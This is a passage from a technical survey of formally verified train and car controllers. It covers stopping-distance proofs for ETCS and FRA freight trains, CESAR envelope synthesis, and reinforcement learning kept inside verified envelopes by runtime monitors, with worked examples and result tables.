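When d = 0, this test is the same as the simple train's. At 20 m/s, with A = 1, B = 2 and T = 1, the train needs 130.75 m to stop and 105.75 m to slow to 10 m/s.

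Platzer and Quesel's first version, based on the official specification, was unsafe. It did not specify where braking had to start, and it let the radio block controller replace an authority with any other, even one ending directly in front of a moving train. The specification does not include the missing constraints, so Platzer and Quesel derived them from the physics and proved them both sufficient and necessary.

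They then used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that the train stays within its authority, that a safe response is always available, and that the train can keep making progress. Further proofs cover a standard type of speed regulator and bounded disturbances such as wind and friction.

This analysis covers one train and its radio block controller. That is enough to rule out collisions if movement authorities never overlap, since each train then stays on its own stretch of track. The proof assumes that the radio block controller divides the track correctly, which requires it to know where each train's rear end is.

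### The forces on a freight train

The basic ETCS model assumes that a train brakes at full strength immediately and that the track is level. Neither assumption holds for a long freight train, whose air brakes take effect gradually as the pressure change travels along the brake pipes. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has a more detailed model of freight trains. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, were the first to prove a controller safe under all the relevant forces in that model. Earlier proofs had left out at least two of slope, curvature, resistance and the delay in the air brakes.

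With the signs rearranged for readability, the equations are:

```
x' = v
v' = a − min(b, C) + slope(x) − curve(x) − r₁v − r₂v²
b' = m
```

Here a is the acceleration or braking that the controller commands directly, from −B to A. The air brakes' contribution b grows at rate m after they are applied, up to a maximum of C. The slope term is positive downhill and negative uphill. Curves slow the train, and so do rolling and air resistance, which the last two terms represent. Those two terms come from the Davis equation, a railway formula.

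A model that omits resistance or curves is merely cautious, because both help the train to stop. Omitting a downhill slope is dangerous. Omitting the air brakes is safe, but assuming that they work at once is not. Suppose a train is moving at 20 m/s. Its immediate braking is 0.3 m/s², the steepest slope on the railway (about 2%) adds 0.2 m/s², and the air brakes build up to a further 0.5 m/s² over 10 seconds. Without resistance or curves, the stopping distances are:

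| Track | Air brakes | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | Ignored | 2,000 m |
| Steepest slope | Build up over 10 s | 414 m |
| Steepest slope | Full force at once | 333 m |
| Level | Ignored | 667 m |
| Level | Build up over 10 s | 308 m |

On the steepest slope, a controller that relied on the 333 m figure would send the train about 80 m past the end of its authority. One that ignored the air brakes would start braking almost 1.6 km too early.

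### Proving a stopping distance without solving the motion

The simple train's proof used an exact formula for the stopping distance, but the freight train has no usable one. Even without air brakes, the solution for its speed contains a tangent function, and no algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves such functions. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer therefore used polynomials that they proved are never smaller than the true stopping distance.

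The proof also has to cover tracks that nobody has specified yet, so it treats the slope as an unknown function that never exceeds a maximum M. The train has a map of the actual slopes when it runs, but the proof relies only on the limits.

The first controller assumes slope M everywhere and ignores air brakes, curves and resistance. Its braking distance is D = v²/(2(B − M)), and it may drive freely only if D would still fit within the distance to e after a full control cycle at maximum power. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer proved this safe by comparing rates of change, as for the simple train. While the freight train brakes, it loses speed at a rate of at least B − M, so D shrinks at least as fast as the distance to e and still fits until the train stops. This kind of argument, called a differential invariant, uses the equations of motion without solving them.

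Three refinements then allow the train to brake later.

**Slope and curvature.** The slope under the train can change only gradually, so the current slope limits how steep the track just ahead can be. How much the slope can change depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which in turn depends on the slope. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer avoided this circularity by starting with a rough upper bound on speed based on M. If the train in the earlier example accelerates at 0.3 m/s² for a ten-second cycle, it cannot exceed 25 m/s or travel more than 250 m. If the slope's effect changes by at most 0.05 m/s² per kilometre, a train on level track gains at most 0.0125 m/s² from the slope during the cycle, rather than 0.2. Its speed after the cycle is then at most 23.1 m/s. They treated curves the same way.

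With air brakes, the braking distance becomes the distance covered while the brakes build up plus the distance covered afterwards. The proof has to distinguish trains whose brakes are already at full force, trains whose brakes will reach full force, and trains that will stop before then. For free driving alone, the proof needs an additional invariant of 14 formulas.

The controller uses the resistance at the current speed to bound how much speed the train can gain in a cycle. This is safe if the train can still accelerate, because resistance increases with speed. If resistance is already slowing the train at full power, resistance will fall as the train slows during the cycle, so the controller goes back to an earlier formula.

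Even with these refinements, the controller is somewhat conservative, because its formula for the braking phase always assumes the steepest slope and no resistance. On level track, the train in the table must therefore allow 414 m for braking when 308 m would be enough.

### How early the trains braked

The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) reported in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* that existing braking software was too conservative and could interfere with normal operations. One of its performance objectives is for trains to stop no more than 1,000 feet short of the end of their authority.

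Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer simulated their verified controller alongside an FRA braking algorithm from 2009, which predicts the stopping distance by calculating the motion in small time steps and then adds a safety offset. The test train had 75 loaded cars. In one test, it approached at 60 mph through a trough, where the track changed from 0.5% downhill to 0.5% uphill. The other test used a crest with 3% slopes.

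| Controller | Trough | Crest |
|---|---|---|
| FRA algorithm with safety offset | 2,021 ft short | 1,539 ft short |
| FRA algorithm without safety offset | 9 ft too far | 14 ft too far |
| Verified controller | 332 ft short | 528 ft short |

In the trough, both the offset algorithm and the verified controller took between 2,200 and 2,300 feet to stop the train, but the verified controller began braking 1,759 feet later.

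The FRA algorithm could not simply drop its offset, because its calculation underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of about 400 end points tried in the trough. Changing the step size can shift the errors in either direction, so the offset has to be large enough for all of them. In the run that overshot by 9 feet, a ModelPlex monitor derived from the verified model gave a warning at the point where the verified controller began to brake. Braking then would have prevented the overshoot.

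A proof can therefore make a controller less cautious, because a proved bound replaces a margin for unknown errors. But these were simulations, and the trough was a favourable case because Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer set the controller's maximum slope to 0.5%, the steepest in the trough. If there were a 2% slope anywhere on the line, the same controller would have to brake earlier in the trough too. The proof doesn't cover the crest result, because it assumes that the locomotives can hold the train on the slope without air brakes, and the locomotives in that simulation were too weak to do so.

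A monitor derived from the envelope is equally conservative. In the example above, it would prevent a learned driver from accelerating on level track even though the train could still stop with more than 100 m to spare. Further training of the driver would not remove this restriction. Feng and colleagues' shield recovers some of this distance by learning the slope while the train runs.

### Filling in the blanks with CESAR

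An expert had to devise each of these bounds. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automated the search for simpler systems. The engineer supplies the possible actions, the plant and the safety condition, and leaves blanks for the conditions that make the actions safe:

```
Assumptions ∧ □ → [(((?□₁; act₁) ∪ … ∪ (?□ₙ; actₙ)); Plant)*] Safe
```

For the simple train, the actions are accelerating and braking. CESAR has to find the loop invariant for the first blank and a test for each action. The resulting formula must be provable, and at least one action must be available wherever the invariant holds.

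These requirements alone are not enough, because an invariant that is false everywhere satisfies them but allows no train to start. Kabra and colleagues therefore rank one solution above another if its invariant covers more states or, when the invariants are equal, if its tests permit more actions. The optimal solution is at least as good as every other.

They describe it with a game between the controller and an opponent. In each cycle the controller chooses an action, and the opponent decides how long the cycle lasts, up to T seconds. The opponent also decides when the game ends, and wins if the system is then unsafe. The optimal invariant I contains every state from which the controller can always win, and the optimal test Gᵢ permits an action if the next cycle is certain to end in I:

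```
I   ≡  [((act₁ ∩ … ∩ actₙ); Plant)*] Safe
Gᵢ  ≡  [actᵢ; Plant] I
```

The symbol ∩ marks a choice made by the controller. A monitor cannot use these formulas directly, because it would have to solve the game during each cycle. CESAR instead solves easier games in which the controller has fewer options. If the controller can win with fewer options, it can also win with all of them, so the result is safe. However, it may exclude some states from which the controller could win.

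In the first such game, the controller chooses one action, braking in the train's case, and keeps it forever. Braking for many cycles in a row has the same effect as braking without interruption, so the loop can be removed and ordinary algebra gives x + v²/(2B) < e. CESAR then finds when one cycle of acceleration preserves this inequality, which gives the familiar test for accelerating.

Some systems can stay safe only by changing action. In one benchmark, a robot that can move only left or down must turn from one corridor into another before it reaches a dead end. From the first corridor, neither direction alone keeps it safe forever. CESAR therefore tries games with one switch of action, then two, and so on, allowing for the controller to make each switch up to T seconds late. With one switch, it finds that the robot can safely start in the first corridor only if the opening is wider than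 the distance the robot covers in a cycle.

To show that an invariant is optimal, one must prove that the opponent can win from every state outside it. For the train, it helps to compare a copy that always brakes with one whose controller can choose any action. The second copy never ends up in a safer position than the first, so if constant braking cannot keep the train safe, no other choice of actions can.

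### What CESAR found

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems using a laptop. KeYmaera X confirmed that every solution was safe. The researchers did the optimality tests by hand.

| Problem | Synthesis | Safety check | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS train | 14 s | 9 s | Yes |
| Sled swerving around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Car at a changing traffic light | 49 s | 44 s | Yes |
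| Parachute | 46 s | 8 s | No |
| Robot steering around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | No |
| Power plant coolant | 49 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Robot in a corridor | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Power station | 26 s | 17 s | Yes |

CESAR's results fell short of optimal only on the two problems whose equations of motion have no solution in ordinary real arithmetic. The parachute problem shows how many safe actions an approximation can rule out. The aim is to keep a falling person below a speed limit, and opening the parachute slows anyone who is falling faster than its terminal speed. But CESAR's test permits opening it only at or below that terminal speed. If the terminal speed is 5 m/s and the limit is 40 m/s, a person falling at 30 m/s could safely open the parachute, but the test forbids it.

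The ETCS problem in the table models the simple train on level track, not the freight train. CESAR depends on quantifier elimination, and the computation this requires limits how much physics a problem can include.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, extended the method to systems with an opponent, such as a car ahead that may brake suddenly. Their program attaches to each step of the model a formula for states from which the controller can still win. It solved the car problem in 91 seconds and took 23 seconds on a version of ETCS in which it also had to work out when the controller should run. It solved 17 of 25 problems about steering a quadcopter around obstacles and ran out of time on the rest. An older tool, NYCS, solved all 25, but it needs a number for every parameter. The newer program can leave quantities such as braking power as symbols,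 so one envelope can serve many trains.

Language models have since taken over some of the expert's work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X checked every step, so a bad suggestion could waste time but not produce a false theorem. When a proof failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. The system proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically, and synthesised envelopes for four.

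One of the five was a train with resistance and gradual air brakes, but no slopes. A batch of four parallel runs proved it safe in 44 minutes for $7, and synthesising an envelope took 41 minutes and cost $5.50. For the synthesis, however, the researchers asked for an envelope based on continuous braking, "even conservatively ignoring rolling resistance and air brakes". Such an envelope requires 667 m for the example train to stop from 20 m/s on level track, more than twice the 308 m it needs with its air brakes.

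## Adaptive cruise control: reinforcement learning inside a verified envelope

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced justified speculative control (JSC), which confines a learning agent to a verified envelope while the real system behaves like the model. Once it stops doing so, JSC lets the agent try any action. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to keep its distance from the car ahead.

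### The algorithm line by line

JSC wraps around an existing learning algorithm and uses two of the monitors that ModelPlex derives from a proved model.

```
1   previous := start;  current := start
2   last := no action
3   repeat until the run ends:
4       if ModelMonitor(previous, last, current):
5           action := choose({a : ControllerMonitor(current, a)})
6       else:
7           action := choose(all actions)
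8       previous := current;  last := action
9       current := environment(previous, action)
10      update(previous, action, current)
```

Lines 1 and 2 set up a first check that always passes, because the previous and current states are the same and the agent has not acted yet. In line 4, the model monitor checks the change from the previous state to the current one under the last action. If the change passes, line 5 removes every action that the controller monitor rejects, and the agent chooses from the rest.

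If the check fails, line 7 gives the agent the full list of actions. Fulton and Platzer call an unverified action speculation and consider it justified by the failed check, hence the method's name. Line 9 carries out the action in the real world or a simulator, and line 10 lets the agent learn from the result. The listing in the paper never updates the stored action, so it would compare every later change with no action. The paper's formal definition uses the last action, as does the version above.

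The learning algorithm enters only through `choose` and `update`, so JSC works with a simple table as well as with a neural network. The experiments used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action leads to state s′ and earns a reward, the usual update is:

```
Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α (reward + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))
```

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions b available next.

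Line 5 needs at least one permitted action, and the listing assumes that one always exists. For the train, this was the fourth proof obligation. The formal definition also covers models without this property by ending the run when no action is permitted, but a moving car would still need to be controlled.

### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem requires an accurately modelled environment. Let u(s) be the state just after action u has set the controls and before anything has moved, and let E(s, u) be the state in which the next cycle begins. Writing ⟦α⟧ for the set of pairs of states that some run of program α connects, the environment is accurately modelled if, for every state s and action u:

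```
(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦Ctrl⟧   implies   (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦Plant⟧
```

The condition requires that whenever the envelope permits an action, the environment responds in a way the plant model allows. It does not restrict what happens after a forbidden action. The model need not be exact, because a model with a bounded disturbance covers any environment that stays within the bound.

If the environment meets this condition, the formula `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` has a proof, and the first state satisfies Init, then the theorem guarantees that the agent stays safe throughout learning. The first check passes, so the agent takes a permitted action. The result is consistent with the plant model, so the next check passes too, and the agent is again restricted to permitted actions. This repeats every cycle, so the agent only visits states that the model can reach, and the safety proof covers all of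 them.

However, the definition compares states only at the start of each cycle, so the theorem alone does not rule out a surge between measurements, like the one in the water tank. The theorem also requires a model monitor that gives no false alarms, and Fulton and Platzer mention that ModelPlex does not always provide one. In a Simplex arrangement, a false alarm only reduces performance, but in JSC it lets the agent act outside the envelope.

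After training, engineers may want to extract the learned policy and use it alone. This is risky because line 10 updates only the values of actions that the agent took. If the envelope always forbade acceleration in some state, the table still holds acceleration's starting value for that state, perhaps 0. If the agent has learned negative values for the permitted actions there, the forbidden action has the highest value.

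Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to extracted policies, provided the engineer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. Their *Safe AI for CPS*, published later the same year, describes extracted policies as safe without repeating this condition. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) advises keeping the monitors on after deployment even if they guided the training, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also points out that a monitor removed after training can no longer stop anything.

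### Two cars on a straight road

The cruise-control model describes two cars by the gap r between them and the relative speed w, which is positive when they are moving apart. Using two numbers instead of two positions and two speeds makes the learning problem smaller. It also makes it more likely that the cars return to a modelled state after a disturbance. With shorter variable names and an explicit clock reset, the model is:

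```
Init  ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ w²/(2B)
Ctrl  ≡  (a := B)
       ∪ (?(r + wT − AT²/2 ≥ (w − AT)²/(2B)); a := −A)
       ∪ (?(w = 0); a := 0)
Plant ≡  c := 0; {r' = w, w' = a, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}
Safe  ≡  r ≥ 0
```

As in the train model, B stands for braking and A for accelerating, though the paper's formula swaps the two letters. Braking widens the gap, so it appears as a positive relative acceleration. The follower may always brake. It may accelerate only if it could still brake in time after accelerating for a full cycle. It may hold its relative speed only when that speed is zero.

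If B = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, a follower closing at 10 m/s needs 100/4 = 25 m to stop closing. Accelerating for one second would use up 10.5 m and raise the closing speed to 11 m/s, which would take another 30.25 m to eliminate, so the envelope permits acceleration only when the gap is at least 40.75 m. The envelope forbids coasting at 10 m/s at any gap, even though coasting for a second from 200 m away would be safe.

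In this model, the follower's choice alone determines the relative acceleration, so the theorem does not cover a leader that brakes unexpectedly. This omission is serious for a real cruise control, but not for a first test of the learning method.

### What the agents learned

Fulton and Platzer divided the possible gaps and speeds into a finite grid and trained two Q-learning agents in simulation, one with JSC and one without. They then ran each learned policy from every initial state except those where even full braking would end in a crash. A run counted as falling behind if the follower braked so much that it lost the leader, and as steady if it neither crashed nor lost the leader. Each row covers 12,848 initial states.

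| Training steps | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Drove steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Guarded | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | Guarded | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | Guarded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The guarded agent also never entered an unsafe state during training, as the theorem guarantees. But its policy was hardly usable for cruise control. It drove steadily from about 2% of the initial states after 1,000 steps, and from fewer than 4% after 100,000. A controller that only braked would also have avoided crashes, but it would always have fallen behind the car ahead.

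The paper's table shows that the guarded policy fell behind more than five times as often as the ordinary one, mostly from states where the ordinary one crashed, although the text reports that it fell behind in significantly fewer cases. The text is right that the guarded policy drove steadily from more states, between three and seven times as many. One plausible reason, which Platzer gives in his 2019 paper, is that a monitor identifies a dangerous action immediately, whereas an ordinary agent has to crash first and then work out which earlier action caused the crash.

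However, the comparison is weak evidence for faster learning in general. After 100,000 steps on a task with three actions and two main variables, the ordinary agent still crashed from 82% of the initial states, so JSC was compared with a very poor learner. The table also gives only one result for each setting and doesn't show how much results varied across repeated training runs.

In a further experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with 5% probability, which the model does not allow for.

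| Training steps | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Drove steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Guarded | 3 | 12,539 | 306 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 10,000 | Guarded | 7 | 12,502 | 339 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 100,000 | Guarded | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Fulton and Platzer attribute all the guarded policy's crashes to the injected errors. There are few crashes, but the policy stays well behind the leader nearly all the time, which leaves plenty of room for a jump of two units. The guarantee also no longer holds. In *Safe AI for CPS*, they argue that a disturbance with only a 5% probability should not be ignored, since it could still happen at some point on a long drive.

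Another experiment used rewards to try to guide the agent, while its actions were unrestricted, back to states where the model holds. The model monitor normally returns only true or false. In this variant it returns the distance between what the model predicted and what happened, and the agent earns more reward the smaller that distance is.

| Perturbation | Crashes with JSC | Crashes with the added reward |
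|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

All three differences favour the added reward, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Slides from Fulton and Platzer's talk give 24 crashes in the last cell instead of 34, which would be a larger effect, but the paper reports no repeated runs that could show whether the effect is real. The experiments are best read as an early demonstration that the monitors can be connected to a learning algorithm and that the theorem holds in a working program.

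### Filtering an agent's actions or overriding them

JSC filters the agent's actions, like a pre-shield, whereas a Simplex decision module overrides unsafe choices, like a post-shield. The difference matters when the action the agent ranks first is unsafe but the one it ranks second is safe. For example, if a learned train driver with 120 m of track left ranked accelerating first and coasting for one second next, a module that overrides it would brake hard, while a filter would let it coast, which is also safe.

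Filtering and overriding also affect learning differently. Under a filter, the agent always experiences the action it chose. If a module overrides the action, the designer has to decide whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one the system carried out, and whether to penalise it for the unsafe proposal. Filtering is easy with three actions, because the monitor can check each one, but harder with a continuous range. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmarks, noted that researchers had mainly used filtering with discrete actions in grid worlds and games. In its tests, replacing unsafe actions worked better than filtering them out or moving them to the nearest safe value.

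*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares the two approaches directly on a simulated highway. Its model lets the car ahead accelerate or brake at any time within its physical limits, which was the main omission of the 2018 model. To be safe, the follower must be able to stop behind the leader's stopping point, even if the leader brakes as hard as possible and the follower brakes only as hard as it can rely on.

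The controller was a neural network that scored three actions: braking, idling and accelerating. It had learned in a simulator where cars ahead rarely braked hard and the controlled car's brakes always worked at full strength. Prebet and colleagues then tested it behind a car making an emergency stop, with the controlled car's brakes at their guaranteed minimum strength. Each version drove 1,000 times from states where a crash was avoidable.

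| Version | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Unsafe actions overridden | 0% | 16.47 |
| Unsafe actions filtered out | 0% | 16.47 |

The filtered network idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the overridden one never idled, but this extra freedom did not measurably increase the filtered network's reward. A filter might matter more on a task where the fallback hurts performance more, such as driving a freight train that loses minutes each time it stops.

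### Freeing the agent when the model fails

JSC and Simplex differ most in what they do when the model monitor fails. A Simplex system hands control to the fallback, whereas JSC gives the agent the most freedom, even though the proof no longer covers the consequences of its actions.

The two-car model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the follower is closing at 10 m/s and the gap, which should be 40 m, suddenly becomes 38 m. Braking needs only 25 m, so if the jump was a one-off, the fallback is still provably safe. But the model monitor has failed, so the agent may accelerate. If it does so for one second, the gap shrinks to 27.5 m and the closing speed rises to 11 m/s. Braking then needs 30.25 m, so a crash is unavoidable.

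The agent may also stay free for more than one cycle. A full model monitor checks the controller's last action as well as the motion, so the forbidden acceleration makes the next check fail even though the motion during that second matched the model exactly.

Fulton and Platzer accept this because, in their view, a wrong model can't justify forbidding any action. Their slides show a car that can brake, accelerate or turn and that meets an obstacle missing from its model. The action that the model classifies as safe leads to a crash. Restricting the car to such actions would rule out whatever manoeuvre might have avoided the obstacle. Platzer adds in the 2019 paper that if every assumption is wrong, "no amount of analysis will make the system safe".

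*Safe AI for CPS* calls the part of JSC that lets the agent act freely a "best-effort attempt" and states that the safety guarantee is lost unless the deviation is bounded. In the related case where no verified model fits the system's observations, it recommends switching to an unverified model only as a last resort.

A forced fallback is easier to justify when the command is bad than when the model is wrong. In *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer prove that a system can recover from a rejected command by replacing it before it takes effect. A physical deviation from the model can't be undone this way. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that backup control requires a state from which recovery is possible and a controller able to achieve it. If the gap in the example had jumped from 26 m to 24 m, full braking would have needed one more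 metre.

Even then, the fallback would have reduced the impact to 2 m/s, whereas an agent that accelerated would have hit the leader at a much higher speed. An agent left in control also has little relevant experience, because it has rarely met such states in training. In a simulator it can try manoeuvres and learn from the crashes, but on a road it would have to find the right one the first time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* takes the Simplex position, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise argues that runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition, "not simply an alarm".

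A fallback can also be the wrong choice. In Prebet and colleagues' model, a car with another car behind it must accelerate rather than brake to stay safe. If engineers had modelled only the road ahead, the fallback could brake in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. To choose a fallback that remains sensible when the model is wrong, engineers need to know what is likely to go wrong, and the proof does not supply that knowledge. For most disturbances on a road, though, slowing down is more likely to be safe than the action a policy selects in situations it was not trained on.

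Prebet and colleagues ran into this problem in practice because their simulator differed from their model so often that the usual model monitor would have switched off JSC's protection in most of the state space. They replaced it with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant, but still had to widen the permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. With this check, the agent in the example would have stayed restricted at 38 m, since it needs only 25 m. However, the check cannot detect a lasting fault, such as weak brakes, until the car has left the invariant.

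Other work tries to keep some guarantee when the original model is wrong. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) acknowledge that neither JSC nor similar methods give formal guarantees once the modelling assumptions fail, and let the agent learn among several verified models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) starts without a known model and learns one with uncertainty estimates. A backup policy takes over when the learned model predicts a possible violation, and the method has a provable lower bound on safety. Feng and colleagues, whose adaptive shields build on JSC, had objected that the guarantees of earlier methods based on Gaussian processes depend on assumptions that are hard to validate.

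## Choosing among several verified models while driving

Justified speculative control relies on a single verified model and does not restrict the agent when observations contradict that model. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer give the agent several models, each with its own safety proof. The agent finds out which model fits while it drives, and until then it takes only actions that are safe in every model that could still be right. The safety guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate, but it does not require anyone to know which one.

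### Changing a model together with its proof

Fulton and Platzer generate new models from existing ones instead of writing and proving each one separately. A verification-preserving model update takes a dL safety formula and a script that proves it, and returns a new formula and a script that proves the new one. Each script, called a tactic, is a program that KeYmaera X runs to construct a proof.

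A model's differential equations are assumptions about the world, so an engineer can change them to fit data or to allow for something that may go wrong. The tests in its controller follow from the equations and the safety condition, so an update that changes the equations must also derive the tests again.

For example, take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One update adds an unknown disturbance d to the car's acceleration. Fulton and Platzer give the resulting model in *Safe AI for CPS*, where d lies between d_min and d_max, and d_max is smaller than the braking rate B:

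| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | v' = a | v' = a + d |
| Distance needed to accelerate for one cycle | vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) | vT + (A + d_max)T²/2 + (v + (A + d_max)T)²/(2(B − d_max)) |
| Loop invariant | gap > v²/(2B) | gap > v²/(2(B − d_max)) |

The original script has only three commands, which assume the initial conditions, apply the loop rule with the stated invariant, and run the automatic prover on what remains. Adapting it therefore mostly means replacing the invariant.

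The library contains other updates. One replaces a symbol such as B with a measured number, in both the formula and the script. Another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations and proves that these are still bounds. A third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and requires the robot to keep clear of the whole circle. (The equations printed for it, x' = −y and y' = −x, actually describe a hyperbola. A circle needs y' = x.)

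The most ambitious update starts without a model and searches exhaustively for differential equations that fit recorded data. It then derives a controller and proves that the controller is safe. The method works for a subset of linear equations whose solutions can be handled in real arithmetic. The proof covers the equations the search found, but the recorded data cannot establish that the system will follow them on its next trip.

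Engineers can also apply updates to the results of earlier updates. With one initial model and five updates, two rounds give up to 31 models. The accurate model then doesn't have to be one the engineers wrote, as long as some sequence of updates produces it. Fulton and Platzer recommend generating the models before deployment, because constructing the proofs takes considerable computation.

### Discarding models that do not fit

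The learning algorithm, called µlearning, gives every candidate model its own controller monitor and model monitor:

```
1   M := all candidate models
2   previous := start;  current := start;  last := no action
3   repeat until the run ends:
4       if the agent has already acted:
5           M := {m in M : ModelMonitor_m(previous, last, current)}
6       available := {a : ControllerMonitor_m(current, a) for every m in M}
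7       last := choose(available)
8       previous := current
9       current := environment(previous, last)
10      update(previous, last, current)
```

Line 5 permanently discards every model that is inconsistent with the latest change of state. Line 6 finds the actions that all the remaining models permit. Discarding a model can only add to these actions, because an action then has to pass fewer monitors.

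The basic algorithm discards a model only when the result of one of the agent's ordinary actions happens to contradict it. An active version also experiments by looking for a permitted action for which the models predict different next states. A setting called the elimination rate determines how often the agent chooses such an experiment instead of exploring or collecting reward.

### A train on wet or dry rails

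Suppose the train from the first example does not know the condition of the rails. On dry rails it brakes at 2 m/s², and on wet rails at 1.5 m/s². Each value gives one candidate model. The train can brake fully, coast, or accelerate at 1 m/s², and each cycle lasts one second. At 20 m/s, it needs this much track to take an action for one cycle and then brake to a stop:

| Action | Dry rails | Wet rails |
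|---|---|---|
| Brake | 100 m | 133.3 m |
| Coast | 120 m | 153.3 m |
| Accelerate | 130.75 m | 167.5 m |

With 160 m left, all three actions are safe in the dry model, but accelerating is unsafe in the wet model. The agent may therefore brake or coast. If it coasts, both models predict the same motion, so it doesn't learn whether the rails are wet or dry. It then has 140 m left, and only braking is safe in both models.

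Braking also distinguishes the models. After one second, the train should be moving at 18 m/s on dry rails or 18.5 m/s on wet ones. If the reading is 18 m/s, the wet model's monitor fails and the agent discards that model:

| Track left | Speed | Candidates | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 20 m/s | Dry, wet | Brake, coast |
| 140 m | 20 m/s | Dry, wet | Brake |
| 121 m | 18 m/s | Dry | Brake, coast, accelerate |

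If the wet model had still been a candidate at 121 m, the agent could only have braked, because coasting on wet rails would have needed 126 m. If the reading had been 18.5 m/s, the agent would have discarded the dry model and kept braking, and the train would have stopped with almost 7 m to spare. An active learner might have tested the brakes at 160 m instead of coasting.

An agent with only the dry model could have accelerated with 140 m left. The train would then have been moving at 21 m/s with 119.5 m left, but on wet rails it would have needed 147 m to stop. The acceleration would have matched the dry model, so the model monitor would have detected the problem only after the train began to brake.

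### The safety and convergence theorems

Fulton and Platzer call a candidate accurate if it has a safety proof and its plant allows the environment's response to every action the candidate permits. They prove that if one candidate is accurate, the agent reaches only safe states. The proof applies the argument for justified speculative control to the accurate candidate. The agent never discards that candidate, because every change of state fits it, and inaccurate candidates can only rule out more actions.

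The theorem also requires every state to have an action that is safe in all the remaining models, which is part of µlearning's definition. The first state must satisfy the accurate model's initial condition, which the proof takes for granted. As in justified speculative control, the accurate model's monitor must never give a false alarm. In µlearning, a single false alarm can permanently delete the only accurate model.

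Under the convergence theorem, an agent using the active version with a finite set of actions eventually discards every model except the accurate one, with probability 1. For each inaccurate model, every state must have an action that is safe in all candidate models and exposes that model as inaccurate. The agent must also discard a model with some fixed positive probability in each cycle where it can. If that probability is 0.1 and there are three inaccurate models, discarding them all takes 30 cycles on average.

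Requiring a suitable experiment in every state is demanding. Even the train fails to meet this condition, because it cannot test its brakes while standing still. The train can start moving, but in other systems the agent may lose its only chance to learn which model is correct. Fulton and Platzer give an example with one variable x and the candidate equations x' = 0, x' = 5 and x' = x. The controller can set x to 1 only at the start, but can set it to 0 at any time. Suppose x' = 0 is the true equation. If the agent begins by setting x to 0, it can discard x' = 5, because x does not rise. But x' = 0 and x' = x both keep x at 0 from then on, so the agent can never tell them apart. Setting x to 1 at the start would have distinguished all three.

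Safety does not depend on convergence. An agent that cannot distinguish two models continues to obey both.

### The case studies

In the main case study, a simulated cruise control changed the relative speed at p times the commanded rate, where p was unknown. Fulton and Platzer used one update to add p to the equations and another to give it particular values. In each of 1,000 training episodes, the simulator chose p at random and kept it constant for up to 100 steps. The µlearning agent never crashed and collected substantially more reward than justified speculative control, which crashed 204 times.

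However, the µlearning agent's models included the disturbance and the other agent's model did not, so the result doesn't show how much the µlearning agent gained by discarding models. Measuring that gain would have required a comparison with an agent that obeyed all the candidate models throughout.

Feng and colleagues later made a comparison of this kind with a simulated aircraft and an intruder. The intruder either follows the rules of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, and so also tries to avoid a collision, or may do anything. An adaptive shield permits gentler manoeuvres once it has evidence that the intruder is following the rules. The results are averages over three training runs:

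| Shield | Reward after training | Crashes during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 987 |
| Without inference | 4.5 | 0 |
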